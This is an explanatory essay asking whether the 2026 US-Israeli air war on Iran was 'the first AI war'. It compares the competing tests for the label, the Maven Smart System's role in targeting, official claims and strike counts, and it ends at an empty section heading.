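# Was the 2026 Iran War "the First AI War"?

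## The 2026 war and how an air strike is prepared

The 2026 Iran war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran from the air, and it had not ended by early December. The US military named its campaign Operation Epic Fury, and Israel named its part Roaring Lion. Both countries used artificial intelligence (AI) software to help prepare their strikes, and commentators soon called the conflict "the first AI war". Others answered that American, Israeli and Ukrainian forces had fought with such software for years. A third group objects to the label because they say it credits or blames software for what people and institutions did.

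### The war from February to December 2026

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Iran answered the same day with missiles and drones aimed at Israel and at US bases in the Middle East. *Timeline* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, records how the war then spread. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group allied with Iran, joined on 2 March. On 3 March a naval commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which operates alongside Iran's regular army, declared that Iran had full control of the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's closure of the strait, a main route for the world's oil, set off a global fuel crisis. On 8 March a clerical assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as the new supreme leader. On 3 April Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E fighter, and a large US rescue operation recovered both crew members. On 8 April the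 US and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire, with Pakistan as mediator.

The ceasefire did not lead to a lasting peace. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and on 13 April the US Navy began a blockade of Iran's ports. Washington extended the truce indefinitely on 21 April, and on 17 June the two sides signed a memorandum meant to end the war. It held for three weeks. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that runs American operations in the region, then accused Iran of attacking three commercial ships in the strait. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Complete Another Round of Strikes Against Iran* (2026) reports that US forces hit about 80 targets on 7 July and about 90 on 8 July. Ward (2026) reported for Reuters that President Trump declared the interim agreement "over" a few hours before the second round. Heavier American strikes followed that weekend, according to the military news site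 Task & Purpose (2026), and Iran fired at US bases in five neighbouring countries.

The fighting has since settled at a lower level. In early November, Iranian talks with Qatari mediators produced altered proposals but no agreement, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end with no breakthrough* (2026). On 7 December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled negotiations and continuing exchanges of strikes. The US was enforcing a second blockade, and Iran still claimed control of the strait. An American pilot had ejected from an F-16 there on 4 December, which CENTCOM preliminarily attributed to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft.

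### Counting the strikes

Most of the argument about AI concerns the first phase of the war, from 28 February to the April ceasefire, and the US and Israeli militaries' published totals cover only that phase. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a US total of more than 13,000 targets between 28 February and 6 April. The Israel Defense Forces' *Operation Roaring Lion* (2026), a summary issued on 20 April, gives Israeli totals of about 10,800 strikes in Iran and over 8,500 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft).

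CENTCOM's total of 13,000 is for targets, while the Israeli total of 10,800 is for attacks. According to the Jerusalem Post (2026), the Israeli attacks hit around 4,000 targets over 38 days, comprising around 6,700 components, and used 18,000 bombs. In this scheme, a whole military base can be one target and each building on it a component. CENTCOM's fact sheet does not explain what it counts as one target. If it counts buildings, its total should be compared with the Israeli figure of 6,700; if it counts bases, with 4,000. *Fury from the Skies*, from the French institute Ifri, gives a joint total of about 24,000 targets, but this is very nearly the sum of American targets and Israeli attacks, so it is of little use as a count of either.

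The American number is also a rounded minimum. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated "more than 13,000" on 8 April, in the briefing transcribed in CNN's *Pentagon Gives Update on Iran War After Ceasefire Reached* (2026). Minutes earlier, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had described a wave of more than 800 strikes the previous night, after the period the fact sheet covers. Any daily or hourly strike rate calculated from these totals is therefore rough at best.

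### From a satellite image to a damage report

The US military divides a strike into six steps, together called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In practice the steps overlap, and the last often leads back to the first. None of them needs AI, and air forces carried out all six when they had only paper maps, photographic prints and telephones. An invented example shows where software can now be used. An army stores missiles in three earth-covered bunkers in a dry valley, with a truck park, a single gate, and a farming village two kilometres down the road.

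Suppose a satellite image of a valley shows eleven long trucks where a month ago there were two. Noticing them is the find step, which is difficult because satellites and drones collect far more imagery than analysts can look at. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to address this problem. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) recounts how the project used machine learning to sort through drone footage and pick out possible militant hideouts. In the valley example, such software would draw a box around each truck, give it a label and a confidence score, and move the image up the analyst's queue. The analyst would then decide whether the label is right.

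Fixing the depot means establishing exactly where it is and what it is. A satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates accurate to a few metres, including height. Identifying the depot takes more than a picture. Analysts may also have intercepted radio calls from the gatehouse, signals from a nearby radar, and a five-year-old file on the site. Software can put all of this on one map. One example is the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the company Palantir that grew out of Project Maven. But if the old file is wrong, the map will be wrong too, even though it looks very convincing. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment of the strike on a girls' school in the town of Minab, which Klare summarises, points to outdated intelligence maps.

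Tracking matters most when a target moves. The depot's bunkers don't move, so tracking there means watching what changes around them, such as when the trucks leave, how many people work at night, and whether villagers use the road past the gate. Software can follow a vehicle from one video frame to the next, or alert an analyst when the usual activity at a site changes. If a truck drives off with a launcher, following it may take several drones in relay, and losing sight of it for a few minutes can mean starting the whole process again.

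The target step turns a known place into a planned attack, and it involves the most people. Specialists choose a bomb and a fuse that will get through the earth cover. Others estimate the damage that the blast and the missiles stored inside would do to the village. A military lawyer advises, and an authorized commander approves, changes or refuses the strike. Software can help with nearly every part of this step except authorizing the strike. According to Klare, the system that US forces used in Iran can identify the unit best placed to attack and propose a direction of approach and a munition. It can also rank candidate targets by strategic importance.

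In the engage step, an aircraft then releases its bombs. For decades, computers have flown much of the route and steered each bomb to its coordinates. Few people would call such a bomb intelligent, because it goes to the point that somebody entered. A weapon that uses a sensor and software to pick out its own target on arrival is a different case.

The last step is assessment. A new satellite image shows that two bunkers have collapsed. The third has a neat hole in its roof, which could mean that the bomb exploded deep inside or that it never exploded. Software can mark the differences between the images from before and after. According to Klare, it can also go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. An analyst who is unsure about the third bunker may recommend another attack, and the chain begins again. Under the Israeli way of counting, the depot would then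 count as one target, three components and at least four strikes.

### The distinctions on which the dispute turns

All the software in the valley so far is decision support. A decision-support system gathers data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then approves. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If the planners had sent a drone into the valley to attack any missile truck it recognised, a person would have approved the mission but not the choice of truck. A weapon can be autonomous without modern AI. Some guns that defend warships against incoming missiles can pick a target and fire by fixed rules, with no machine learning. A system that uses AI extensively can also leave every attack decision to a person. Klare describes the American system in Iran as decision support, so anyone who calls this an AI war because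 "machines chose the targets" has to show that the human approval was only a formality.

That is a serious possibility because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. An officer who has seen two hundred correct recommendations will probably give less thought to the next one, especially with a dozen more waiting. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warning that approval could become "a mere formality". Whether that happened in Iran depends on how long reviewers spent on each target, what they could see, and how often they said no.

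People also use "AI" for two different technologies. Computer vision, which found the trucks, is machine learning that detects and classifies objects in images and video. A large language model is an AI model trained on text that summarises, answers questions and drafts. An officer might ask one for every missile depot within range of a certain airbase, then have it condense forty reports on the valley into a page for the commander. A vision model may mistake a water tanker for a missile transporter, while a language model may write a fluent summary containing a detail that appears in none of the reports. Newer language models also accept images, which blurs the boundary, but the distinction still matters a great deal for the history. The Pentagon has worked on computer vision for targeting since 2017, whereas Klare says that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was added to the Maven software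 in late 2024. People who mean language models may therefore see a good deal that was new in 2026, while those who mean computer vision will see little.

Militaries distinguish deliberate from dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting strikes targets prepared in advance. The depot is a typical case, since planners could have kept a folder on it for years, with the coordinates measured and the bomb chosen. Dynamic targeting strikes targets found during operations, such as the truck that leaves the depot with a launcher on the second night of the war. In a briefing on 31 March, Hegseth defined it more narrowly, as strikes in which a pilot receives a new target after takeoff, based on fresh intelligence (Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). He counted 200 such strikes the previous night. Caine reported more than 4,000 dynamic targets for the whole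 38 days, a little under a third of the American total. *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* (Lopez, 2026), a report from the Pentagon's news service, also describes dynamic targets as ones that appear once aircraft are in the air.

The difference between deliberate and dynamic targets matters for any claim about speed. With a deliberate target, software may have done its work months before the war, in which case the number of strikes in a day depends mainly on aircraft, tankers and bombs. With a dynamic target, the whole chain has to run before the truck disappears into a tunnel, and minutes saved in the fix or target step can decide whether the strike happens. If AI affected the tempo of the campaign, the effect is most likely to be found among the 4,000 dynamic targets. Other factors could also explain the tempo there. Caine linked the shift towards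 mobile targets to growing American air superiority, which by late March allowed B-52 bombers to fly over Iranian territory.

### What is secret, and who is talking

Much of the evidence that would settle the dispute is classified. The public does not have the target lists, the number of recommendations that officers rejected, the time they spent on each, or the software's error rates in Iran. CENTCOM's fact sheet lists dozens of types of aircraft, ships and missile systems but no software, and ends with a reference to "special capabilities we can't list here!"

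Official statements are the most plentiful source, and they establish that US forces used AI but not how much depended on it. In a video briefing on 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, spoke of "a variety of advanced AI tools" that sift data in seconds, as Klare reports. When Caine explained the dynamic strikes a month later, he praised the command system and the skill of the force but did not mention AI. Officials also have a reason to present the war as a victory. On 8 April Hegseth called Iran's missile programme "functionally destroyed", but just before he spoke, CNN's correspondent had told viewers that Iran retained roughly half of its missile-launching capability.

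Anonymous officials sometimes supply what the briefings leave out. The New York Times relied on such officials for the judgement that the Minab strike was probably due to human error and not to new technology. The officials may well have seen the files, but outsiders cannot check their claims or know why they made them. Sworn declarations, which are written statements to a court, deserve more trust on the points they cover because a witness can be prosecuted for lying in one. But they cover only what the lawsuit is about, and each comes from a party trying to win the case.

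Companies and their customers also demonstrate the software in public. The fullest official description of Maven that Klare cites came from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who called the system "revolutionary" at Palantir's conference on 12 March. Such demonstrations are good evidence of what the software can do with data chosen for the occasion, but much weaker evidence of how tired officers used it during air strikes on Iran.

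## Which wars have been called the first AI war, and by what test

Before February 2026, soldiers and journalists had called two other conflicts the first AI war, and an Israeli officer had come close to saying it of a third. Hardly any of them explained what would make a war an AI war. Each cited a particular fact, and these facts differ enough to imply at least six separate tests.

### Israel's claims from 2021 to 2025

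The phrase "first AI war" spread after Guardian of the Walls, Israel's 11-day operation against Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza in May 2021. *The AI game changer*, a Jerusalem Post article by Ahronheim from that July, reported that the Israeli military called the operation the first AI war because of how it had found targets. The army had gathered its data on armed groups in Gaza onto one platform, and soldiers in the intelligence unit 8200 had written programs that searched for new targets during the fighting. A senior officer spoke of hundreds of targets, enough to let the army fight for as long as it needed. The Jerusalem Post reported that Colonel Yoav, who commanded the unit's AI work, later told a conference that new digital methods had helped produce 200 targets, and that producing that many had sometimes taken almost a year in the past.

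The army had good reason to tell this story. It had set up a Digital Transformation Division in 2019 and was trying to become a "smart army" under a multi-year plan, and a war that AI had helped to shorten would make both look successful. Ahronheim also interviewed the head of research at Rafael, an Israeli arms manufacturer, who called AI a buzzword but discussed two of Rafael's own products as examples of AI.

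The claim became broader as other people repeated it. At the time, a senior officer called the operation "a first-of-its-kind campaign for the IDF", a claim about one army, but the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war* extended it to the whole world. Dunhill (2021), in *First "AI War"* for the popular-science site IFLScience, also called the operation the first AI war, but because of a swarm of AI-guided combat drones. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the London defence institute RUSI, traces the early "AI war" headlines to the Israeli claim and warns that secrecy and disinformation leave few reliable details about the systems. Yet Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Dehumanization of ISR* later used "first AI war" as an ordinary description, in a sentence about machine learning that closely resembles Ahronheim's, without saying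 that the phrase came from the IDF.

The Gaza war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 was soon called the first AI war too. Klabin, in *AI is everywhere since October 7*, attributes the label to "many" and contrasts Gaza with Iraq and Afghanistan, where American-led forces had used AI mainly for intelligence analysis and drone operations. In September 2025 a former senior Israeli officer, speaking anonymously, told The Jerusalem Post that Israel's whole war, in Gaza, Lebanon, Yemen and Iran, was the world's first AI war. He had helped to design the army's digital overhaul, so he was assessing work he had a part in. He said that on some days the army had 400 new targets and struck half of them the same day, whereas in 2009 it had found only 50 to 100 in a year. He also said that 80% of Israeli strikes during the ground war in Lebanon were "AI-driven", a term that could cover anything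 from choosing the target to sorting the photographs. The newspaper added that many people would name other wars, and recalled the claim of 2021.

Two months earlier it had published an argument for another candidate, the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Gity (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Iran War Established a New Standard*, called it the first large conflict in which AI was "indispensable". Gity is a lieutenant colonel with more than 22 years in Israel's Directorate of Defense Research and Development, so he too was judging the work of his own institution. He pointed to thousands of targets struck in 12 days, and to systems that combined sensor data and ranked targets without continuous human attention, though he said that people validated every final strike. A count of targets does not establish that AI was indispensable, because that would require an estimate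 of what the air force could have hit without the software.

### The label in 2026

On 10 March 2026, ten days into the war, The Times of London ran the headline "The First AI War: US and Israel Use Iran to Test Autonomous Tech". IDSA's *The First AI War* (2026), a commentary from an Indian defence institute, cites that headline and argues that the label is more than rhetoric. Its main evidence is that the US used AI decision support throughout the kill chain and that there were nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. IDSA had no software to sell, but it wanted governments to agree on limits for military AI, and its case sounds more urgent if the war was a turning point.

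GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) called Syria the first social media war, Ukraine the first drone war and Iran the first AI war. Such a series mostly gives a news outlet a memorable opening. The article's reason for giving Iran the label was that the world's strongest military had embraced AI. This test depends more on who uses the technology than on the technology itself, so Israel could not have met it in 2021, whatever its software did.

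Palantir had far more at stake because it sells the Maven Smart System, which GZERO Media values at $1.3 billion. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Bloomberg TV that people would look back on Iran as the first large-scale combat operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by AI. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reproduces his remarks. In the same interview, he urged the Pentagon to buy a much wider variety of experimental weapons. Sankar knows the product, but he was predicting how people would judge it in hindsight when the war was less than a month old.

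Three more uses of the label appeared within a week in late March. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, asked in *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026) whether Iran was the world's first major AI conflict. It was followed by Fresh Air's *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (2026), an American public radio interview, and *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast. All three featured Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter with a new book on Project Maven whose subtitle includes "the Dawn of AI Warfare", so they shouldn't count as three independent judgements.

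Both interviews also limit the claim to the United States. Tonya Mosley, the Fresh Air host, spoke of "America's first AI-fueled war", and the Carnegie introduction calls Iran the first full-scale AI war for the United States. Both descriptions could be true even if Israel had fought an AI war years before. Manson told Mosley that the war was "AI-infused" and gave American precedents for it. US personnel had used Maven to find Russian equipment for Ukraine from 2022, and in February 2024 CENTCOM used it to narrow down some of the 85 targets that US forces struck in Iraq and Syria.

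The Indonesian defence analyst Andi Widjajanto is unusual in defining the term. In *AI war has arrived, but the revolution isn't done* (2026), he argues that in earlier wars AI did one job at one point in the process and people did the rest. In Iran, he writes, connected AI systems ran every step from finding a target to assessing the damage, "without human processing between steps", and commanders were left to authorise. This is a clear test, but his account of how the war met it is doubtful. He says that an American attack drone, LUCAS, made its final targeting decision with no human authorisation. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM as saying that humans always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Cooper's assurance doesn't settle what happened either, but Widjajanto's description needs better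 support than the speed of the campaign.

### Six tests and their different answers

The table lists the tests these speakers used, mostly without stating them. The middle column gives the leading candidate for each test, assuming the claims made for it are true.

| What makes it an AI war | Leading candidate for the first | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Any military use of AI | The 1991 Gulf War, at the latest | Whether the software of the time was really AI |
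| AI central to choosing targets | Gaza, in 2021 or after October 2023 | How many of the targets came from AI |
| AI across a whole campaign by a major power | Iran, 2026 | Whether AI mattered at every step |
| Language models in a major war | Iran, 2025 or 2026 | When the models began to affect operations |
| Weapons that choose targets themselves | Ukraine, or no war yet | What counts as choosing |
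| Both sides fighting with AI | Ukraine | How much either side depended on it |

The candidate for 1991 is a logistics program called DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. It helped American planners work out how to move an army overseas, but did not find targets or guide weapons. The plan for such a move is a huge database of units and cargo, each with a route and a schedule. With DART, a planner could display the plan on a map, correct errors, run a simulation to see whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything in time, and then try a different version.

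According to *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), a report by BBN, one of the companies that built DART, engineers installed the software at US Transportation Command between 13 and 17 August 1990, about two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The project then switched from a demonstration to urgent work on Desert Shield, the deployment of US forces to the Gulf. Planners used DART for portions of that deployment, and BBN credits it with cutting a routine plan analysis from three days to one. US European Command also used DART that winter, according to Berliner, Thacker and McCormack's *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (1992).

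The military used DART in the war, but how much of it was AI is less certain. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded it under a programme for "knowledge-based" planning, which counted as AI at the time. Yet Berliner and colleagues state that existing systems already performed all of DART's major functions in some form. Most of the improvements they list are modern workstations, a better database and a graphical interface. These alone would have greatly helped a planner who had been waiting days for results from a central computer.

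Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites a 1994 US Commerce Department report for the claim that DART alone repaid everything the government had spent on AI research over 30 years. Tate doesn't show the calculation, and he was introducing a volume of papers from the research programme that had produced DART. The claimed reduction from three days to one is more modest and safer to repeat, though it too comes from a builder of the system.

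Few people would call the Gulf War an AI war because of a scheduling tool, but a test that excludes logistics would also exclude much of what the Pentagon does with AI now. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the military uses most of its AI for office work and for operations such as maintenance and moving supplies. Widjajanto's list of early military AI is even looser. It includes GPS-guided bombs, so almost any recent air campaign would qualify as an AI war.

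If the test is whether AI was central to choosing targets, the case for 2021 is weaker than the Israeli military claimed. Ahronheim reports that the army had already collected thousands of targets in Gaza over the two years before the operation, and Yoav's 200 were added to these. The 200 may have been the most valuable because they were new, but they were probably a small share of the total. The case is stronger for the fighting after October 2023 if AI produced most of the new targets, which the former officer put at 400 on some days.

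Words such as "large-scale", "full-scale" and "major" make the test depend on the size of the campaign and the power of the country fighting it. The American strikes of February 2024 are too small by that measure, since CENTCOM's total for Iran in 2026 is more than 150 times as large. The software must also have mattered across the campaign, because size alone would qualify wars fought without AI, such as the Second World War. The New Arab's *How AI is transforming how the war on Iran is being fought* (2026) applies this second test when it describes AI as playing "a central rather than a supporting role". Gity makes much the same claim for June 2025. The case for 2026 therefore depends on either requiring a campaign led by a major power or showing that AI did considerably more in 2026 than in June 2025.

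If the test is the use of language models, the first AI war came later. Mosley introduced Claude as a model that millions of people use every day, and Manson said that within Maven it could help with everything short of the decision. Maven has included Claude only since late 2024, so American use of the platform in Ukraine in 2022 and in the strikes of February 2024 doesn't meet this test. The war of June 2025, in which American forces also took part, came after Claude joined Maven, so the 2026 war is first only if language models played no significant part in the earlier one. Israel's use of language models in Gaza could make the date earlier still.

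None of this requires a weapon to select its own target, which is what many people imagine when they hear "AI war". Dunhill's drone swarm and Widjajanto's account of LUCAS point towards that test, but IDSA credits LUCAS only with autonomous and swarm manoeuvres, not with choosing targets. Rafael's head of research told Ahronheim that the company's Windbreaker system, which protects tanks, has to identify and destroy an incoming shell within seconds, too fast for a human decision. If such defence counts, the first AI war may have been earlier and much smaller than any proposed so far, but there may not have been one yet if only attacks on people, vehicles or buildings count. Manson told Bateman that the US had tried out autonomous drones and armed jet skis in and around Ukraine, but that automatic target recognition on American drones had not been successful.

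Another test is whether both sides used AI, and nearly all the claims for Iran concern only one side. In *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, the cybersecurity company Recorded Future judges that AI almost certainly improved Iran's hacking and propaganda, but finds no independent confirmation that Iranian forces used it on the battlefield. The company thinks Russia may have passed on to Iran AI-enabled drone tactics that it had refined in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces, meanwhile, were receiving targets that Americans had found with Maven. Both armies in that war therefore had some help from AI, so by this test Ukraine comes before Iran. GZERO Media had already called Ukraine the first drone war.

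## The case that Iran was the first AI war

Most people who call Iran the first AI war know that Israel and Ukraine had already fought with AI. They argue that 2026 was different because the world's strongest military ran an entire campaign with AI software. American staffs used it as their ordinary working system, no longer as a trial or the tool of a single unit. RTÉ called the war the first time the US military had deployed its AI capability on such a large scale.

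In this form, the case is consistent with most of the precedents. Patricia Brennan, a serving US Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that AI-enabled warfare is not new to the Middle East, and that the Iran war showed what decades of American investment in faster targeting could achieve. Even Chatham House, which does not regard Iran as the first AI war, sees it as a sign that AI-supported targeting is becoming normal.

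The main software in question is the Maven Smart System. By March 2026 the US military was using it in every combatant command, the large headquarters that run American operations around the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The case therefore depends on what staff at those headquarters do with Maven and how much of the war against Iran they used it to run.

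### How the Maven Smart System works

The fullest public account of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents, Katrina Manson's book and news reports. It distinguishes Maven as a whole, a Pentagon programme whose many parts include the computer-vision models, from the Maven Smart System, the platform on which staffs see the results and act on them.

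The platform shows drone video and radio calls on one map, so an officer studying the missile depot in the valley can go from one to the other, even though such sources often come in incompatible formats. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, a figure CSIS takes from Manson, and people in the industry say the number has grown a good deal since. Before Maven, analysts consulted several separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's founding director, said they spent about 97% of their time collecting the data and 3% analysing it.

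In the demonstrations, the vision models' detections appear in yellow boxes on the same screen, where an analyst can confirm or correct each label. People could not do this first search unaided. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

A truck in a yellow box is only a detection. To make it a target, the officer moves it into a targeting workflow, in effect a shared entry that staff pass from one stage to the next. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated this step at Palantir's conference. *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile commentary by Bivens, quotes him saying "left click, right click, left click" as he did it. At the next stage, choosing a course of action, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for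 the attack, and the user can compare how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs. In the valley, the algorithm might rank a fighter ten minutes away first, until somebody points out that its bombs can't get through the earth cover.

Once the user has chosen, the strike order can go out from the same screen, which then shows the result from drones or satellites. Stanley's main boast was that the system joined these steps. Staffs had previously needed eight or nine systems and had moved detections between them by hand. At the same event, Palantir said it was proud of its part in the process, according to heise online's *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain*.

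Palantir can automate the last steps further. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026), a report for the defence publisher Janes, company representatives said that a person could approve a target and leave the software to connect the sensor to the weapon. In one example, the software sent a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to release the missile. In trials, a soldier approved targets and passed them on from a phone or tablet. None of these examples comes from Iran.

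Demonstrations also make approval look quicker than it probably is, because one user seems to do the work of the weapons specialists, the lawyer and the commander. The Pentagon has not published how many stages a target in Iran went through.

There is much less evidence of how staffs used the platform during the war. Klare describes Maven "as employed in Iran", but the description comes largely from Stanley's conference talk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls Maven a key enabler of the campaign, citing media reports. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from Iran for its article *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). Arab Reform Initiative's *AI and the US-Israel-Iran War* calls the conference demonstration the most open example of what the system can do. It cites Manson for the estimate that US forces used Maven to strike about 10,000 targets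 in Iran, but outsiders still can't trace any of those targets from the yellow box to the damage report.

The best-known measure of Maven's value also predates the war. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the platform to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with about 20 people, where the original cell had more than 2,000. By March 2026, Modern Diplomacy's *AI Accelerates Warfare In Iran But Raises Urgent Humanitarian Risks* (2026) was describing this as the corps using AI to reduce a team of 2,000 analysts to 20. The corps had no such team to reduce, and the figures compare an exercise with a war fought two decades earlier, when much else was different.

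### What officials have said about its use

In his video of 11 March, which DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes at length, Admiral Cooper also said that advanced AI tools "can turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even ...". He named neither the tools nor the processes. His claim is believable for sifting data, such as searching a day's images for missile launchers, but not for the whole kill chain, which includes the decision to bomb. Officers could not weigh that decision properly in seconds, and Cooper himself reserved it for humans.

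At a Pentagon briefing during the ceasefire, Cooper, the commander of the campaign, said he had met teams "employing AI every single day" (New Kerala, 2026). This remark is less quoted but may help the case more, because it describes the routine use on which the case rests.

Stanley told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), dated 14 May, that the Maven Smart System had more than 50,000 users, with hundreds working in it at the same time. He wrote that the same display served troops in the field, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the president. He also reported that the number of users had risen fourfold, daily consumption of AI data had risen eightfold, and the time needed to synchronise targeting in CENTCOM's region had fallen from weeks to hours.

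Elsewhere in the statement, Stanley says that Maven and a companion data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". If synchronising takes hours, it can't be part of a process that takes seconds, so he must mean two different kinds of work, though he defines neither. Synchronising presumably means fitting targets, aircraft and timing into one plan, and the seconds may refer to the sifting that Cooper described.

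He doesn't date the fourfold rise either. A fourfold rise to 50,000 implies a starting point of 12,500 users, and CSIS reports more than 20,000 as early as May 2025. If the two counts are comparable, the growth began well before the war. That would support the argument that Maven was already an established tool, but it would also mean that the war didn't create the demand.

The usage figures that the Pentagon gave Breaking Defense support the same conclusion. During the campaign, classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next, and unclassified use by 38%. Since a major war didn't even double classified use, staffs must have been using the system a great deal already. Peak daily use measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, rose by 4,425%, and on one day it reached about 20 billion. The token total can't show how much the models affected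 the choice of targets, because an automatic summary uses tokens whether or not anyone reads it.

Stanley is also in charge of the programme he was describing, so he has good reason to present the war as a success for Maven. He told Congress that the question was no longer whether such software works, but how to extend it to more than three million users across the department. At a technology exhibition earlier that month, he said his biggest fear was running short of computing power. His testimony still carries more weight than his talk at Palantir's conference, because members of Congress can ask him for the classified numbers.

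### The decision to make Maven permanent

On 9 March, in the second week of the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record. Such a programme is formally approved and has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Feinberg wanted the change complete by the end of the fiscal year in September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) is based on a copy of his memo; CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders. Funding for Maven was already growing. Palantir's first contract for it, in May 2024, was worth $480 million over five years, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. For 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and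 a related battle-management system, according to CSIS.

For supporters of the "first AI war" label, this is about the strongest institutional evidence possible, because a military doesn't give an experiment a permanent budget line. But Feinberg signed the memo too early for it to be a judgment on the war. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told DefenseScoop that she had expected the move because contracts had grown and deployment had widened the previous year.

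The memo's wording also complicates the case. Feinberg wrote that the new status would help turn Maven "from a promising initiative" into an enduring and fully supported capability, even though American forces were already using it every day in a major war. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET, explained that Maven lacked formal training because the armed services tend to organise it only for programs of record, and Maven was not yet one. She also thought that Maven had grown so quickly because it had so little structure. So in March 2026 Maven was widely used, but the services had not yet fully absorbed it.

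A former senior defence official raised a more basic doubt, saying that a platform that shows commanders the situation and one through which they command are "two fundamentally different things". As a program of record, Maven could in theory begin to do the targeting itself, instead of "just coming up with targets" for people to review. If that change still lay ahead, Maven's role in Iran was narrower than Stanley's phrase "all from one system" suggests. The Pentagon declined to say whether Maven would become the centre of its command network, and cited operational security when asked about the handover between its offices.

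### Warnings to aircrews

The most precise claim about speed concerns warnings to aircrews, not the choice of targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the US Air Force's special operations command, made it at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 12 May (*To Receive Testimony on the United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). On the first day of the war, he said, a small team realised that MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft were in danger over Iran. National intelligence systems could detect the threats, but the reports were top secret, and people had to downgrade them to secret before passing them to a crew. That took 20 to 30 minutes, by which time the warning might be useless. The team used AI "bots" to downgrade the reports and deliver them to the cockpit two or three seconds after detection. People supervised the process but no longer carried out each step.

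Conley said that data indicated the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days, but he didn't give the data. Air Force Times (2026) set his claim beside the losses, which included about 24 Reapers that Iran reportedly destroyed. Iran might have shot down many more aircraft without the warnings, so those losses don't refute him. But any estimate of aircraft saved depends on a guess about how many would have been lost without the warnings.

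The gain in speed is still plausible, because the slow part was rewriting reports to reveal less about their sources, which software can do quickly. A warning of a missile battery is far more useful after three seconds than after half an hour. But the tool only partly fits the case for an AI war. Conley never called it Maven, and he said the team had originally come together for something completely different. A few clever people improvised the tool, whereas AI in this war was supposed to have moved beyond improvisation.

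Other commanders at the hearing were further behind. Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson of Army special operations said his command used AI mostly to predict when helicopters would need maintenance, and he described battlefield uses largely as still to come. Major General Peter Huntley of the Marines was trying to bring data from many sensors onto one screen for a possible conflict in the Pacific. "We are not there yet," he said. Their answers make it harder to argue that the US military as a whole had switched to AI by 2026, though neither general was describing CENTCOM's air campaign.

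### Khamenei and the "sixty seconds"

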